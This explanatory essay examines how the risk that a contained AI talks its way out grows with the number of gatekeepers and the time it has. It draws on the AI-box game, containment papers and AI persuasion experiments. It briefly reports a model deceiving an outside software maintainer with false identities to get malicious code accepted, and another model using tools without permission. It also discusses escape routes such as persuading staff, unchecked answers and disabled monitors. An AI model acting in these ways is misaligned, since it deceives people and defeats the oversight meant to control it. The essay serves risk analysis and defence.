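# Many gatekeepers and repeated attempts: how the risk from a contained AI grows with people and time

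## The AI-box game and the argument from many gatekeepers

An AI box is any arrangement that keeps an artificial intelligence from acting on the world except through limited contact with people. In early versions of the idea, the box was a sealed computer with no network connection and one text terminal, where somebody typed questions and read answers. With current systems, it is more often a set of permissions. For example, an AI may be allowed to write code but not install it, or to read a company's documents but not send email. In both cases, somebody can loosen the restrictions. A gatekeeper is a person whose action could give the contained AI access that its operators do not intend it to have. Release is that action, whether it gives the AI full access or only a little.

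Containing an AI appeals to people because it seems to make safety independent of the AI's aims. A system with bad aims can do little to pursue them if it can only talk. The standard reply is that talking may be enough, since a person can open the box and a capable enough AI could persuade that person to do it. Much of the debate relies on a role-play called the AI-box game, in which one person plays the AI, another plays the gatekeeper, and the AI player tries to get out by talking. The game has one gatekeeper and usually lasts about two hours. A real system may talk with thousands of staff or users for years, and it may need only one of them to give way. These differences suggest that the real danger is much greater than the game implies, although other differences between the game and reality suggest that it is smaller.

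### The 2002 game and its rules

The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began the game in 2002. His web page of rules opens with the argument that led to it. One speaker proposes keeping an AI on sealed hardware with a single channel to the original programmers. The other answers that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than any person, would make its gatekeeper want to let it out. The first speaker cannot imagine what such an AI could say, since a gatekeeper can always say no. The second then offers to play the AI in a private chat and to pay $10 if the gatekeeper doesn't let the AI out. Yudkowsky played this game against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean that July, the second time for $20. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* puts the total at five games, of which he won three.

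The claim under test was that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". This is a claim about someone who has resolved in advance to refuse, who knows what is coming and who has every right to decide. The rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game all serve to isolate that case:

- There is one gatekeeper, with sole power over the decision and with the social right to make it as well as the physical ability.
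- The gatekeeper must keep talking for an agreed minimum time. Yudkowsky advises AI players to ask for at least two hours.
- The gatekeeper may not consult real friends or make the AI argue before an imagined committee.
- The AI player may lie and manipulate inside the story but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let it out. Tricking someone into typing the words of release does not count.

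In return, the gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. People have kept playing by nearly the same rules, which a player summarises in the 2024 account *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

The situations that the game's rules exclude matter more here than those they allow. Yudkowsky conceded that with lax security a real AI could escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone", but he set that case aside as a different question. Security specialists would count the janitor as part of the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can get at a system. For a boxed AI, the relevant attack surface is every person and every conversation that could lead to its release. The game reduces this to one person and one conversation, which is sensible for testing whether a resolute person can be persuaded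 at all, but leaves out nearly everything that varies between organisations.

Yudkowsky did list variants for future tests, and several of them add people the original game leaves out. In one, the AI must convince all or most of a committee. In another, a single player simulates the committee. A third has a gatekeeper who, like the janitor, can free the AI but has no right to. He also suggested letting the AI win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a "Trojan Horse" gift, with a third party judging whether it had succeeded. The variant closest to a real workplace has several gatekeepers who can each free the AI alone but are only allowed to do so together. The AI can talk secretly with any of them, and each can report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not. Yudkowsky said he lacked the time for games this complicated and left them to anyone who wanted to try.

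He also called the results of the completed games "strictly anecdotal evidence". The secrecy rule weakens that evidence further. Neither player may reveal anything beyond the outcome unless both agree, so that outsiders cannot claim the same words would have failed on them. But the rule also prevents outsiders from checking whether the winning approach would work on a real employee guarding a real system, or whether it depended on both players knowing that nothing would happen afterwards.

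### The argument in premises

Later writers on containment treated the game as evidence about real systems, or argued without it that an AI could manipulate its gatekeepers. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper on secure environments for testing highly capable AI, cites Yudkowsky's wins and later replications as evidence that people are easy to manipulate. It concludes that beyond some level of intelligence, an untrusted system should not hold two-way conversations. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), which diagrams the risk as a set of linked events, lists persuading or tricking "any gatekeepers who can remove containment" as one escape route. The number of gatekeepers therefore matters, because if forty people can each remove containment, the AI needs to persuade or trick only one of them.

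The version of the argument that relies most on people and time is in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), a paper about messages from extraterrestrials. It describes a scenario in which alien code runs on a computer on the moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. The paper argues that even with these precautions, human researchers have to talk with the AI, since otherwise the experiment has no point. The researchers have feelings and go home after work, and some may pity the confined AI. The paper concludes, by analogy with dictatorships, that the AI "will be eventually released".

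Put together and tidied up, the argument from many gatekeepers runs as follows:

1. A human playing the AI has sometimes won release from a single forewarned gatekeeper, by text alone, in about two hours.
2. A real AI of the kind that worries people would be more persuasive than a human player.
3. It would talk with many more people.
4. It would have much more time.
5. It needs only one person to give way, once.
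6. Therefore the chance that someone releases a real AI is higher than the chance that a gatekeeper loses the game.

The first premise is fair if it means only that people determined to refuse sometimes give in. A handful of games between volunteers is enough to establish that, but not to estimate how often an employee would give in. Yudkowsky at first accepted only opponents who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded, so they were not a random sample of any organisation's staff.

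Experiments now support the second premise, which used to be speculation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned more the more they persuaded. After conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a charity.

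So a human player is no longer a good stand-in for the most persuasive partner a gatekeeper might face. But neither experiment closely resembles persuading a gatekeeper to release an AI. Participants had not been told to refuse, and they could change their minds about a policy without breaking a rule or losing a job. The AI's advantage also came from writing faster and at greater length than people do. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Limiting how much and how fast a boxed AI can write might therefore considerably weaken the second premise, at least for systems like those tested. The AI would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and most gatekeepers have never had to resist anyone that persuasive.

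The literature's view of the third premise has changed. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) assumed that only a very small number of people would need to deal with a highly capable AI directly. According to the paper, an organisation could screen and train these people carefully, which made the problem easier than ordinary workplace security. Nine years later, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week. But most of those people could not widen a system's access even if they wanted to, so they do not add to the number of gatekeepers.

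The fifth premise depends on how the organisation works. The rules of the game make one person's decision final. In a company, one person's decision may be final for some kinds of access and have no effect for others.

### Where reality favours the AI

More gatekeepers give the AI more chances to succeed, and also a wider range of people to try. The game pits the AI against someone chosen for confidence, while a large staff also contains people who are tired or resentful, and perhaps a few who already believe that the system ought to be free. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* describes the risk that an employee deliberately releases an AI for ideological reasons. The AI would hardly need to persuade such a person. One gatekeeper chosen at random will probably not be like that, but a staff of several thousand is more likely to include someone who is.

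Time also helps the AI, partly because people find it hard to stay alert. A player in the game has to be on guard for only one evening and knows when it ends, so refusing for two hours is mostly a matter of stamina. A real gatekeeper does the job for years, and nothing happens for nearly all of that time. Long contact also lets the AI learn about the gatekeeper, who may come to rely on it. The AI may still fail, since gatekeepers can also grow warier with experience.

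The game defines a win so strictly that the gatekeeper can do things that could free a real AI and still not lose. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI does not win if the gatekeeper accepts the blueprint for a complex manufacturing device, or gives the AI a restricted internet connection that can still send requests to any address. Yudkowsky notes that a real AI could obviously use either to escape. In reality both would be partial release, though neither would feel like letting the AI out. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* points out that the actions that free an AI can look harmless or unrelated to it, especially to non-specialists who do not understand the consequences of plugging something in.

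*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes an incident from late July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. To pass the test, the model tried to get a volunteer who maintained a piece of public software to accept malicious code. It used false identities, pressure by email and untrue reassurances, though nobody had prompted it to do so. The attempt failed because of human vigilance. The incident shows a current system deceiving a real person who was outside the organisation running the test and had never agreed to guard anything, although the model was not trying to escape containment. The rules of the AI-box game would not treat that person as a gatekeeper or count the deception.

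### Where reality favours the gatekeepers

The most obvious difference on this side is that releasing a real AI has consequences. Commenters in *AI box role plays*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argue both for and against the idea that this makes a guard harder to persuade. A guard who believes the world is at risk should resist more than a player with $10 at stake. But a player set on winning can ignore everything the AI offers, because the cures and warnings are make-believe, whereas a real guard may be offered a real cure and have reason to want it. The first consideration seems stronger wherever gatekeepers know what they are guarding. It has little force for the janitor, or for an engineer approving the fortieth permission request of the week, since neither believes anything important is at stake.

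Real gatekeepers can also stop talking. The game's rules forbid this for the agreed time and rule out every other form of delay. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think it over, Yudkowsky allows the AI player to announce that a week has passed and carry on, without giving the gatekeeper any extra time to think. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, another LessWrong post, says that a person outside the game would call the argument plausible, sleep on it and perhaps run it past some other smart people. Much of the persuasion that works on one person immediately would fail after a delay and a second opinion, and the game removes most such checks.

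The game also removes any independent check on the AI player's claims. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player may simply declare that it has supplied one. The AI player also decides what any simulated test reveals and what the gatekeeper sees when inspecting the AI's source code. Yudkowsky justifies the rule about source code by arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its own code and fake the appearance of its thoughts. That may be right for the kind of AI he had in mind. But a less advanced AI would not control the results of a laboratory test, and if a test showed that one of its claims was false, the gatekeeper would lose some trust in it.

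The rules bar the gatekeeper from arranging to destroy the AI's hardware as soon as it argues for its freedom, so the AI player loses only time when an argument fails. In a real organisation, someone can report a failed attempt, and managers can then stop the conversations or shut down the system. This difference affects the risk from repeated attempts more than any other on the list. An AI that approaches a thousand people gets a thousand chances only if the first few hundred refusals have no such consequences.

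*The AI Box Box*, an essay by a newcomer to LessWrong, combines several of these complaints. In the usual game, the AI can go free by convincing one isolated person to take one action. The essay argues that anyone who knew about the danger would avoid this arrangement and use something closer to a legislature. Whether or not committees help, the criticism of the game is sound, because a loss by a gatekeeper with no colleagues, no laboratory and no way to leave is weak evidence of how a gatekeeper with all three would do.

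*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, raises a more radical objection from the opposite camp. It calls boxing "quaint", since companies now do everything they can to connect their systems to the internet. It adds that talking with even one person gives an AI a way to affect the outside world. If one employee carries out the AI's designs without fully understanding them, the AI can act through that employee without persuading anyone to release it. If this is right, counting gatekeepers understates the danger, but the count remains useful. Systems that can browse the web still lack other kinds of access, such as to their own stored parameters or to the controls of the software that monitors them, and people decide whether to grant it.

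### Why the conclusion needs an estimate

Some of the differences make release more likely than in the game and others make it less likely, so the premises do not settle the conclusion. Suppose, using invented figures, that a gatekeeper in the game gives way half the time, and that a real AI makes a thousand independent attempts, each a conversation in which it tries to bring about release. If precautions hold the chance of success to one in a million per attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in a thousand, which is five hundred times lower than in the game. If the chance per attempt is instead one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent, which is higher than in the game. All five premises can be true in both cases.

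Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Levy and colleagues break the risk into a chain of steps: how often a sensitive decision comes up, whether a person discusses it with the AI, whether the AI tries to persuade them, whether it succeeds, and whether the decision then takes effect. They asked eight researchers who had worked on loss of control or related problems about five scenarios from AI companies. Almost every scenario ranked as the most dangerous in one researcher's answers and the least dangerous in another's, largely because they disagreed about how well persuasion would work.

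An estimate of the risk starts with a list of the people who could release the system and what their action would give it. The next step is to estimate p, the chance that one attempt on one person succeeds. The risk then depends on N, the number of different people approached, and on any shared weakness that makes many of them give in or resist together, so that their responses can't be treated as independent. Repeated attempts on the same person, m of them, need separate treatment because someone who has refused nine times may not have the same chance of giving in as someone new. The estimate must also account for how much safeguards reduce the risk, mainly through r, the chance that somebody reports an attempt and the report stops the rest, and shared approval, a rule that release needs the consent of several people. Real cases in which one person among many gave way can then be used to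 check the result.

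## Who could let the system out, and what counts as success

An organisation can count its gatekeepers only after it has decided which box they are guarding. A company that runs a language model keeps the model's stored parameters on its own servers, limits what the model can do on the internal network, and monitors its activity. Different people can lift each of these restrictions. A customer who connects the same model to an office email system creates another, smaller box, whose gatekeeper is the customer's own administrator. The list of gatekeepers therefore starts with the kinds of access the AI is not meant to have, then gives the acts that would provide each kind and the people able to perform each act.

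As *The AGI Containment Problem* points out, software can enforce a policy on whom the AI may communicate with, but developers have to set that policy. Anyone who can change the policy or get around the software belongs on the list, provided the AI can reach them. Someone who can plug in a network cable but never reads anything the AI writes is not the target of any attempts, so they don't add to N. If the AI persuades an engineer to send that person to plug in the cable, the attempt counts as one on the engineer.

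### Authority, ability and errands

A few people have the authority to widen the AI's access. They might include a head of research, the members of a security committee, or an engineer whose job is to grant permissions. To succeed with one of them, the AI has to get that person to knowingly grant it more access. This situation is the closest to the AI-box game, and one such decision could amount to full release. An organisation can at least name these people and train them, though training may not help with everything. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* warns that the high stakes of the job can cause stress, which can lead to mistakes.

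Many more people can widen the AI's access but have no authority to do so. Engineers hold passwords, contractors maintain servers, and cleaners can reach the sockets, like Yudkowsky's night janitor. The AI succeeds if it gets one of them to, for example, copy a file to an outside machine, approve a piece of code or switch off an alarm, even if that person doesn't think of it as letting anything out.

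Some of these acts are tempting even if the AI never asks for them. The *Guidelines* warned that researchers might break something essential to security to work around an annoying limitation, and that developers might disable a tripwire, a monitor that shuts the AI down when it detects an anomaly, if it seemed to be raising false alarms. Such accidents don't count toward p, because nobody attempted anything. But they suggest that p is higher when the AI asks for something the employee already wanted to do.

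A company's number of employees is a poor estimate of how many people have this ability. Most of a sales team cannot copy a model's parameters. Most AI companies also train their systems on rented cloud computers, as Yudkowsky and Soares note on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, so some people who can access the machines work for another company.

Users can't open the developer's box, but they can act outside it on the AI's behalf by running a program it wrote, passing on a message or spending money. Some have already tried to do this for a chatbot. These actions don't in themselves count as release, because they don't give the AI access that its operators forbid. They can lead to release if the message persuades a gatekeeper, or if the program gives the AI control of a computer that its operators can't monitor. Both routes require a further step after the user agrees, and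 that step has its own chance of success.

### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a company has 50 people with authority to release its system, 5,000 other staff and a billion users, and that the AI makes one attempt on each of them and nobody interrupts it. The values of p below are made up, and only the differences between them matter. The last column multiplies N by p to give the expected number of successes, which is the average over many repeats of the same situation.

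| Group | N | What counts as success | Invented p | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with authority | 50 | Knowingly approving access that the AI is not meant to have | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0005 |
| Other staff | 5,000 | Doing something that gives the AI part of that access, knowingly or not | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Users | 1,000,000,000 | Carrying out an errand for the AI in the outside world | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

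The last column adds up to about a million expected successes, nearly all of them errands, so the total is almost no guide to whether anybody will let the system out. Suppose the company improves its training and halves the chance of success with ordinary staff. The expected number of releases falls from about 0.5 to about 0.25, a large improvement, but the total of about a million also falls by only 0.25. A manager watching only the total would conclude that the training had been a waste of money.

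Mixing the columns is a worse mistake. Multiplying a billion users by the staff's p of 1 in 10,000 gives 100,000 expected releases, although no user in the example can release anything. Anyone who argues from "a billion people talk to it" to "one of them will let it out" makes this mistake unless they explain how a user's errand reaches a gatekeeper.

It seems better to keep the rows separate than to combine them into a single number by weighting each kind of success by the harm it would do. The combined number would depend mostly on the weights, and there is even less evidence for those than for p.

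The 5,000 in the middle row is also too crude for real use. If only 400 of those people can reach the parameters, N should be 400 for theft of the parameters, though it may be larger for switching off a monitor. Splitting the row takes some work, but an organisation can do it from its own access records, without a theory of persuasion.

### From a few screened people to a billion users

Early discussions of boxing assumed very few gatekeepers. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that about fifteen years ago, sceptics expected any advanced AI to deal only with highly trained and suitably paranoid gatekeepers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on confined AIs that can only answer questions, describes the simplest version of the plan as boxing the AI and choosing "the least corruptible gatekeeper we can find". The paper recommends many further precautions, but the plan still has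 only one gatekeeper.

In 2017, the *Guidelines* assumed a small group of screened and trained people that was not much larger. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy did not say how many people it would include, and they added that its members might face extremely clever trickery.

Their reasoning fits the laboratory test they had in mind, in which developers could physically disconnect the system from the internet. It doesn't fit the way companies use AI in 2026. OpenAI told reporters in December that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and more than 100 million customers pay for it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg. The weekly figure was 100 million in November 2023. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that paying customers make up 8.5 percent of weekly users,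 which also implies a total of about 1.2 billion.

Other companies report similar numbers. Google's Gemini app has a billion monthly users, and Meta said in autumn 2025 that more than a billion people a month used its assistant. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026), the Polish report that collects these figures, cautions against comparing monthly counts with OpenAI's weekly ones. Adding the three figures would not give the total number of people either, because many people use more than one product.

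The number of staff has grown too. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to a regulatory filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). At least four in five of those 5,300 employees had joined within the previous 21 months. OpenAI had 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, a Financial Times story carried in The Indian Express. OpenAI had not confirmed the plan.

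Headcount matters mainly when most employees deal with the AI, as they do at Anthropic. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that the research, engineering, sales and operations teams all use Claude, the company's AI model. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code. It also runs experiments, processes training data and automates safety audits, while engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing its work.

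Anyone who reviews code that could change what the AI has access to is acting as a gatekeeper. In the third quarter of 2026, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average, so an engineer who spent as many hours on review as before could give each line only a small fraction of the attention. Claude also reviews code, which should catch many ordinary faults. Its review is less reassuring about deliberate faults, because the copy that reviews the code might share the aims of the copy that wrote it.

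So the 2017 assumption no longer holds for how many people have contact with the AI, though it may still hold for how many have authority over it. Neither company's headcount shows how many people are allowed to copy a model's parameters or turn off its monitoring, and the number could be as small as Babcock and his colleagues imagined. For an estimate, the biggest change is in the middle group, the people with some technical ability to help the AI. In a laboratory with a disconnected test system, most of them would never have talked with the AI, but now many of them talk with it all day.

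A company could temporarily restore something like the old conditions by letting a small screened team test each new model before anyone else uses it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy doubted that developers would accept the more burdensome kinds of containment, because those who did would fall behind in a race. Their doubt applies less to a short period of restricted testing, which is much less burdensome than permanent isolation. But the testing protects only against a system whose bad aims show up during the test.

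### Alice, who never opens the box

Yudkowsky and Soares think that counting gatekeepers misses the main problem, which is that an AI's builders have to let something out of the box, if only a design, to get the cures and new technology they want. They grant that the builders could easily stop the AI from affecting the world by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but it would then be safe but useless.

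In their example, the AI is allowed to talk only to Alice, who carries out its designs without fully understanding them. She orders the parts, mixes the chemicals or runs the code. They argue that the AI can then act on the world through her.

The argument doesn't depend on a clever enough AI being able to manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper, though Yudkowsky and Soares believe it could, and people often take that to be the claim. Alice may be incorruptible. She breaks no rule and gives the AI no forbidden access, but she carries out its designs because that is her job. In the terms of the table, N is one and p for release may be zero, yet the AI still acts on the world every working day, so a perfect record of refusals would not show that the arrangement was safe.

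The argument also fits present practice better than the older picture of a sealed machine does. Companies want AI to read email and use the web because systems that can do so earn more money. Some systems also act without waiting for a person to let them out, and a gatekeeper offers no protection if the system already has access and doesn't need to ask. TVN24 reports that OpenAI dropped the planned launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after finding that it continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this was risky.

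The usual reply is to restrict what people ask the AI. If Alice may ask only narrow questions whose answers she can check, she no longer has to carry out plans she doesn't understand. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes several ways to do this, including allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each such answer carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, so a hundred carry at most about 158 bits, roughly twenty characters of ordinary computer text, which leaves very little room for a persuasive speech. The *Guidelines* add the precaution of securely shuffling the answers before anyone reads them.

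Another method is to check a random sample of the AI's answers. The operators ask only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, then pick perhaps a thousand and solve those questions in full. They pick them only after the AI has answered, because an AI that could tell which questions were tests might answer those honestly and lie on the rest.

If a fraction f of all answers is false, the chance that k random checks find no false answers is about (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>. With a thousand checks and f at 0.3 percent, that chance is about 5 percent, so a thousand clean checks are good evidence that fewer than three answers in a thousand are false. But an AI that lies once in a million answers would pass the same test 99.9 percent of the time. Random checking is a good way to measure how often the AI is wrong, but it is poor at catching a single lie told when it matters most,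 and an AI that waits for that moment may need only one lie.

For some questions, the operators can check every answer. Anyone can verify the factors of a large number by multiplying them together, no matter how hard they were to find or what aims the system that found them had. The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares succeeds in these cases, because the AI has done something useful and Alice understands everything she has to rely on. But the AI may still choose which true answers to give, or which problems to leave "undetermined", and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* accepts that the AI could push human development in a particular direction through the content of its answers.

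Most of what companies want from AI is harder to check than factoring. A new drug or a large program may pass every test its users think of and still contain a deliberately planted flaw. The same paper warns of technology with undetectable "poison pills", and of an AI becoming so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off. *The AGI Containment Problem* accepts that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice questions could stop it from talking its way out, but says that the limit would severely hamper its usefulness. This concedes much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Safety and usefulness are compatible where results are easy to check, but that covers much less work than AI companies are selling.

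Release still matters under the Alice argument. While the AI acts only through Alice, it works at her speed, and her employer can stop it by telling her to stop. A copy of the AI running on somebody else's computer has neither limit. An estimate of release therefore measures a real danger, but it leaves out the harm an AI could do through people who are following the rules. That harm should be estimated separately, using how often people act on the AI's work without being able to check it.

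## How likely one conversation is to succeed

The table of staff and users used invented values of p because nobody has measured the chance that a real AI could talk an employee into releasing it. Two kinds of evidence are partly relevant. Gatekeepers in the AI-box game had to refuse to release the AI, but they faced a human persuader and almost nothing depended on the outcome. Experiments since 2025 have tested AI persuaders on thousands of people, but those people were not guarding anything.

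### The record of the games

After Yudkowsky won his two games in 2002, for stakes of $10 and $20, people began to offer him thousands of dollars. He checked that his opponents could afford to lose the money, then played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he explains that he stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. He also thought the later opponents were just curious, and not really convinced that even a superhuman AI would fail to persuade them.

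The other AI player with a long public record is Tuxedage, a LessWrong user who lost his first game and played again about seven months later. Before the second game, he researched the moral views and opinions about AI of his opponent, SoundLogic, and wrote a script of thirty to forty possible approaches, although he expected to have time for only seven or eight. SoundLogic, who had won every earlier game as gatekeeper, let him out, and Tuxedage won $40.

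Many people then challenged Tuxedage, and he accepted the two highest bidders, who each paid $300 for the game, with $750 at stake if he won. He lost both games, which lasted two and a half hours and five hours. Later he beat an anonymous gatekeeper and gave his record as three wins and three losses. That record seems to include a game he won as the gatekeeper, when the AI player conceded after 80 minutes. If so, he won two of his five games as the AI.

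A few other people have reported games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper who gave way to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake. Wins by gatekeepers attract less attention, though *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, a LessWrong post, records one. In the comments on the 2024 account, three people say they won as gatekeeper, and one of them wonders whether most such wins go unreported because they seem too predictable to write up. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage called wins by the AI player "the exception rather than the norm". In 2013 he knew of only three people who had won as the AI, though he believed a great many games had been played. The published record therefore probably overstates how often the AI player wins.

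Justin Corwin may have run a much larger series. According to the AI Alignment Forum's wiki page *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he ran 26 trials with no time limit, on people he approached himself. The page doesn't list how many he won, only that he and Yudkowsky both got out many times but not every time. A commenter under Tuxedage's post remembered a series, possibly the same one, in which every gatekeeper let the AI out except a woman who thought AI research immoral and refused to keep discussing it. The commenter called this memory "extremely fallible", so Corwin's trials can't go into an estimate without a first-hand report. If such a report confirmed the result, the series would outweigh all the other games combined.

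### What three wins in five can fix

Yudkowsky's three wins in five games suggest a chance of 60 percent, but so few games are compatible with very different chances. The usual way to show this is a 95 percent interval. Its lower end is the chance of winning at which three or more wins in five games would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.15.

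Its upper end is the chance at which three or fewer wins would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

1 − 5p⁴(1 − p) − p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.95.

So the five games are consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Adding Tuxedage's two wins in five gives five wins in ten and narrows the interval to roughly 19 to 81 percent. Both intervals assume that every game had the same chance of success and that the gatekeepers were typical of the people of interest. The ten gatekeepers were not typical, because Yudkowsky at first chose people who were sure they could not lose, and Tuxedage chose people who would pay the most to play.

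The stakes may have mattered too. In Yudkowsky's five games and the three of Tuxedage's for which he gives the stakes, the AI player won all three games played for $40 or less, but only one of the five played for hundreds or thousands of dollars. If the stakes made no difference and the four wins fell at random among the eight games, all three low-stakes games would be wins about one time in fourteen. This is suggestive evidence that higher stakes make gatekeepers harder to persuade, which would be good news for organisations, since a gatekeeper who released a real AI would lose far more than $750.

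But the expensive games differed in other ways. One of Tuxedage's paying opponents, Alexei, worried about loopholes and got the rules changed so that the gatekeeper decided what was true in the story. If the AI argued that people were dying every day because of its confinement, Alexei could reply that in this world nobody died. The other opponent had studied Tuxedage's published accounts of how he played, guessed his main techniques and misled him for half the game. This gatekeeper thought there was a large chance they would have given in without that preparation. This is slight evidence that training people on an attacker's methods helps.

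People who have played the game intensely have strong opinions about p, but their forecasts were poor, so there is little reason to trust their figures. SoundLogic first gave Tuxedage a 1 percent chance of winning, raised it to 10 percent after hearing about earlier games, and lost. Tuxedage then gave himself a 90 percent chance against Alexei, before the rules changed, and an 85 percent chance against the other bidder, and lost both games. Both men who beat him still believed afterwards that he would defeat an average person 80 or 90 percent of the time.

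A commenter on the 2024 account offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no AI player could win. An AI player should accept such a bet if their chance of winning is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The commenter predicted that nobody would accept. Even if nobody did, that might only mean that few people want to risk $1,000 on an exhausting game against a stranger.

Secrecy is another problem, which Tuxedage partly addressed by letting earlier opponents read the logs of two games and confirm that the players had kept to the rules. This makes it unlikely that the results were invented, but outsiders still don't know why the gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper who worries about AI might give in to the AI player because a public win would make others take the danger seriously. The same worry should make that person harder to persuade when guarding a real system, so any wins of this kind make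 p look higher than it is.

The games show that a skilled human has more than a remote chance of success when they have hours with a person who must keep listening. The results don't establish whether that chance is 20 percent or 80 percent, and they provide no figure for an employee at work.

### Experiments with AI persuaders

The experiments have the opposite strengths. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four between October 2025 and May 2026, on 6,923 people, and registered their plans for each before collecting data. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policies, talked by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The difference between the groups measures the effect of the persuasion.

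| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament began with 1,154 people and kept roughly the top tenth. The debaters included four world champions, and the most persuasive people in each of the selected groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their score rose by one point, which could easily be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated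 how persuasive each of 275 people was, and none was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to the debaters' speed and length, the AI lost its lead over the coached group and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants felt lied to had almost no connection with how much of what they read was false.

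Making many claims works best on someone who has fourteen minutes and no way to check them, but an employee acting as gatekeeper can check them later. Limiting how much a contained system writes would help only partly, since the limit in the experiment reduced the AI's effect on people's views from 14 points to about 10.

The share of people who switch from opposing a policy to supporting it is a closer guide to the chance of success than an average shift in points, because switching, like release, either happens or doesn't. In the same experiments, 48 percent of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of humans.

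The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with the AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised an extra 21 pence per person and the canvassers less than 7. Much of this threefold advantage came from larger gifts by people who gave something. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. This share is the relevant figure for release, because a gatekeeper's enthusiasm doesn't increase the damage from letting the system out.

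The effects also faded. When the researchers followed up with participants in the first three experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's average effect among those who answered had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 to almost nothing. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Fading does little to reduce the risk if the gatekeeper can act during the conversation. It helps if acting requires a form, a meeting and a waiting period, although the follow-up does not show how much of the effect disappears in the first few days.

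Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used a simpler yes-or-no measure of whether a person supported a policy at the end. In August 2025 they assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues. The first was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. On this issue, some participants talked with one of four AI models, some watched a human advocate on video for 30 to 60 seconds, and some watched an unrelated video. The AI conversations raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the advocate's video by 13.5.

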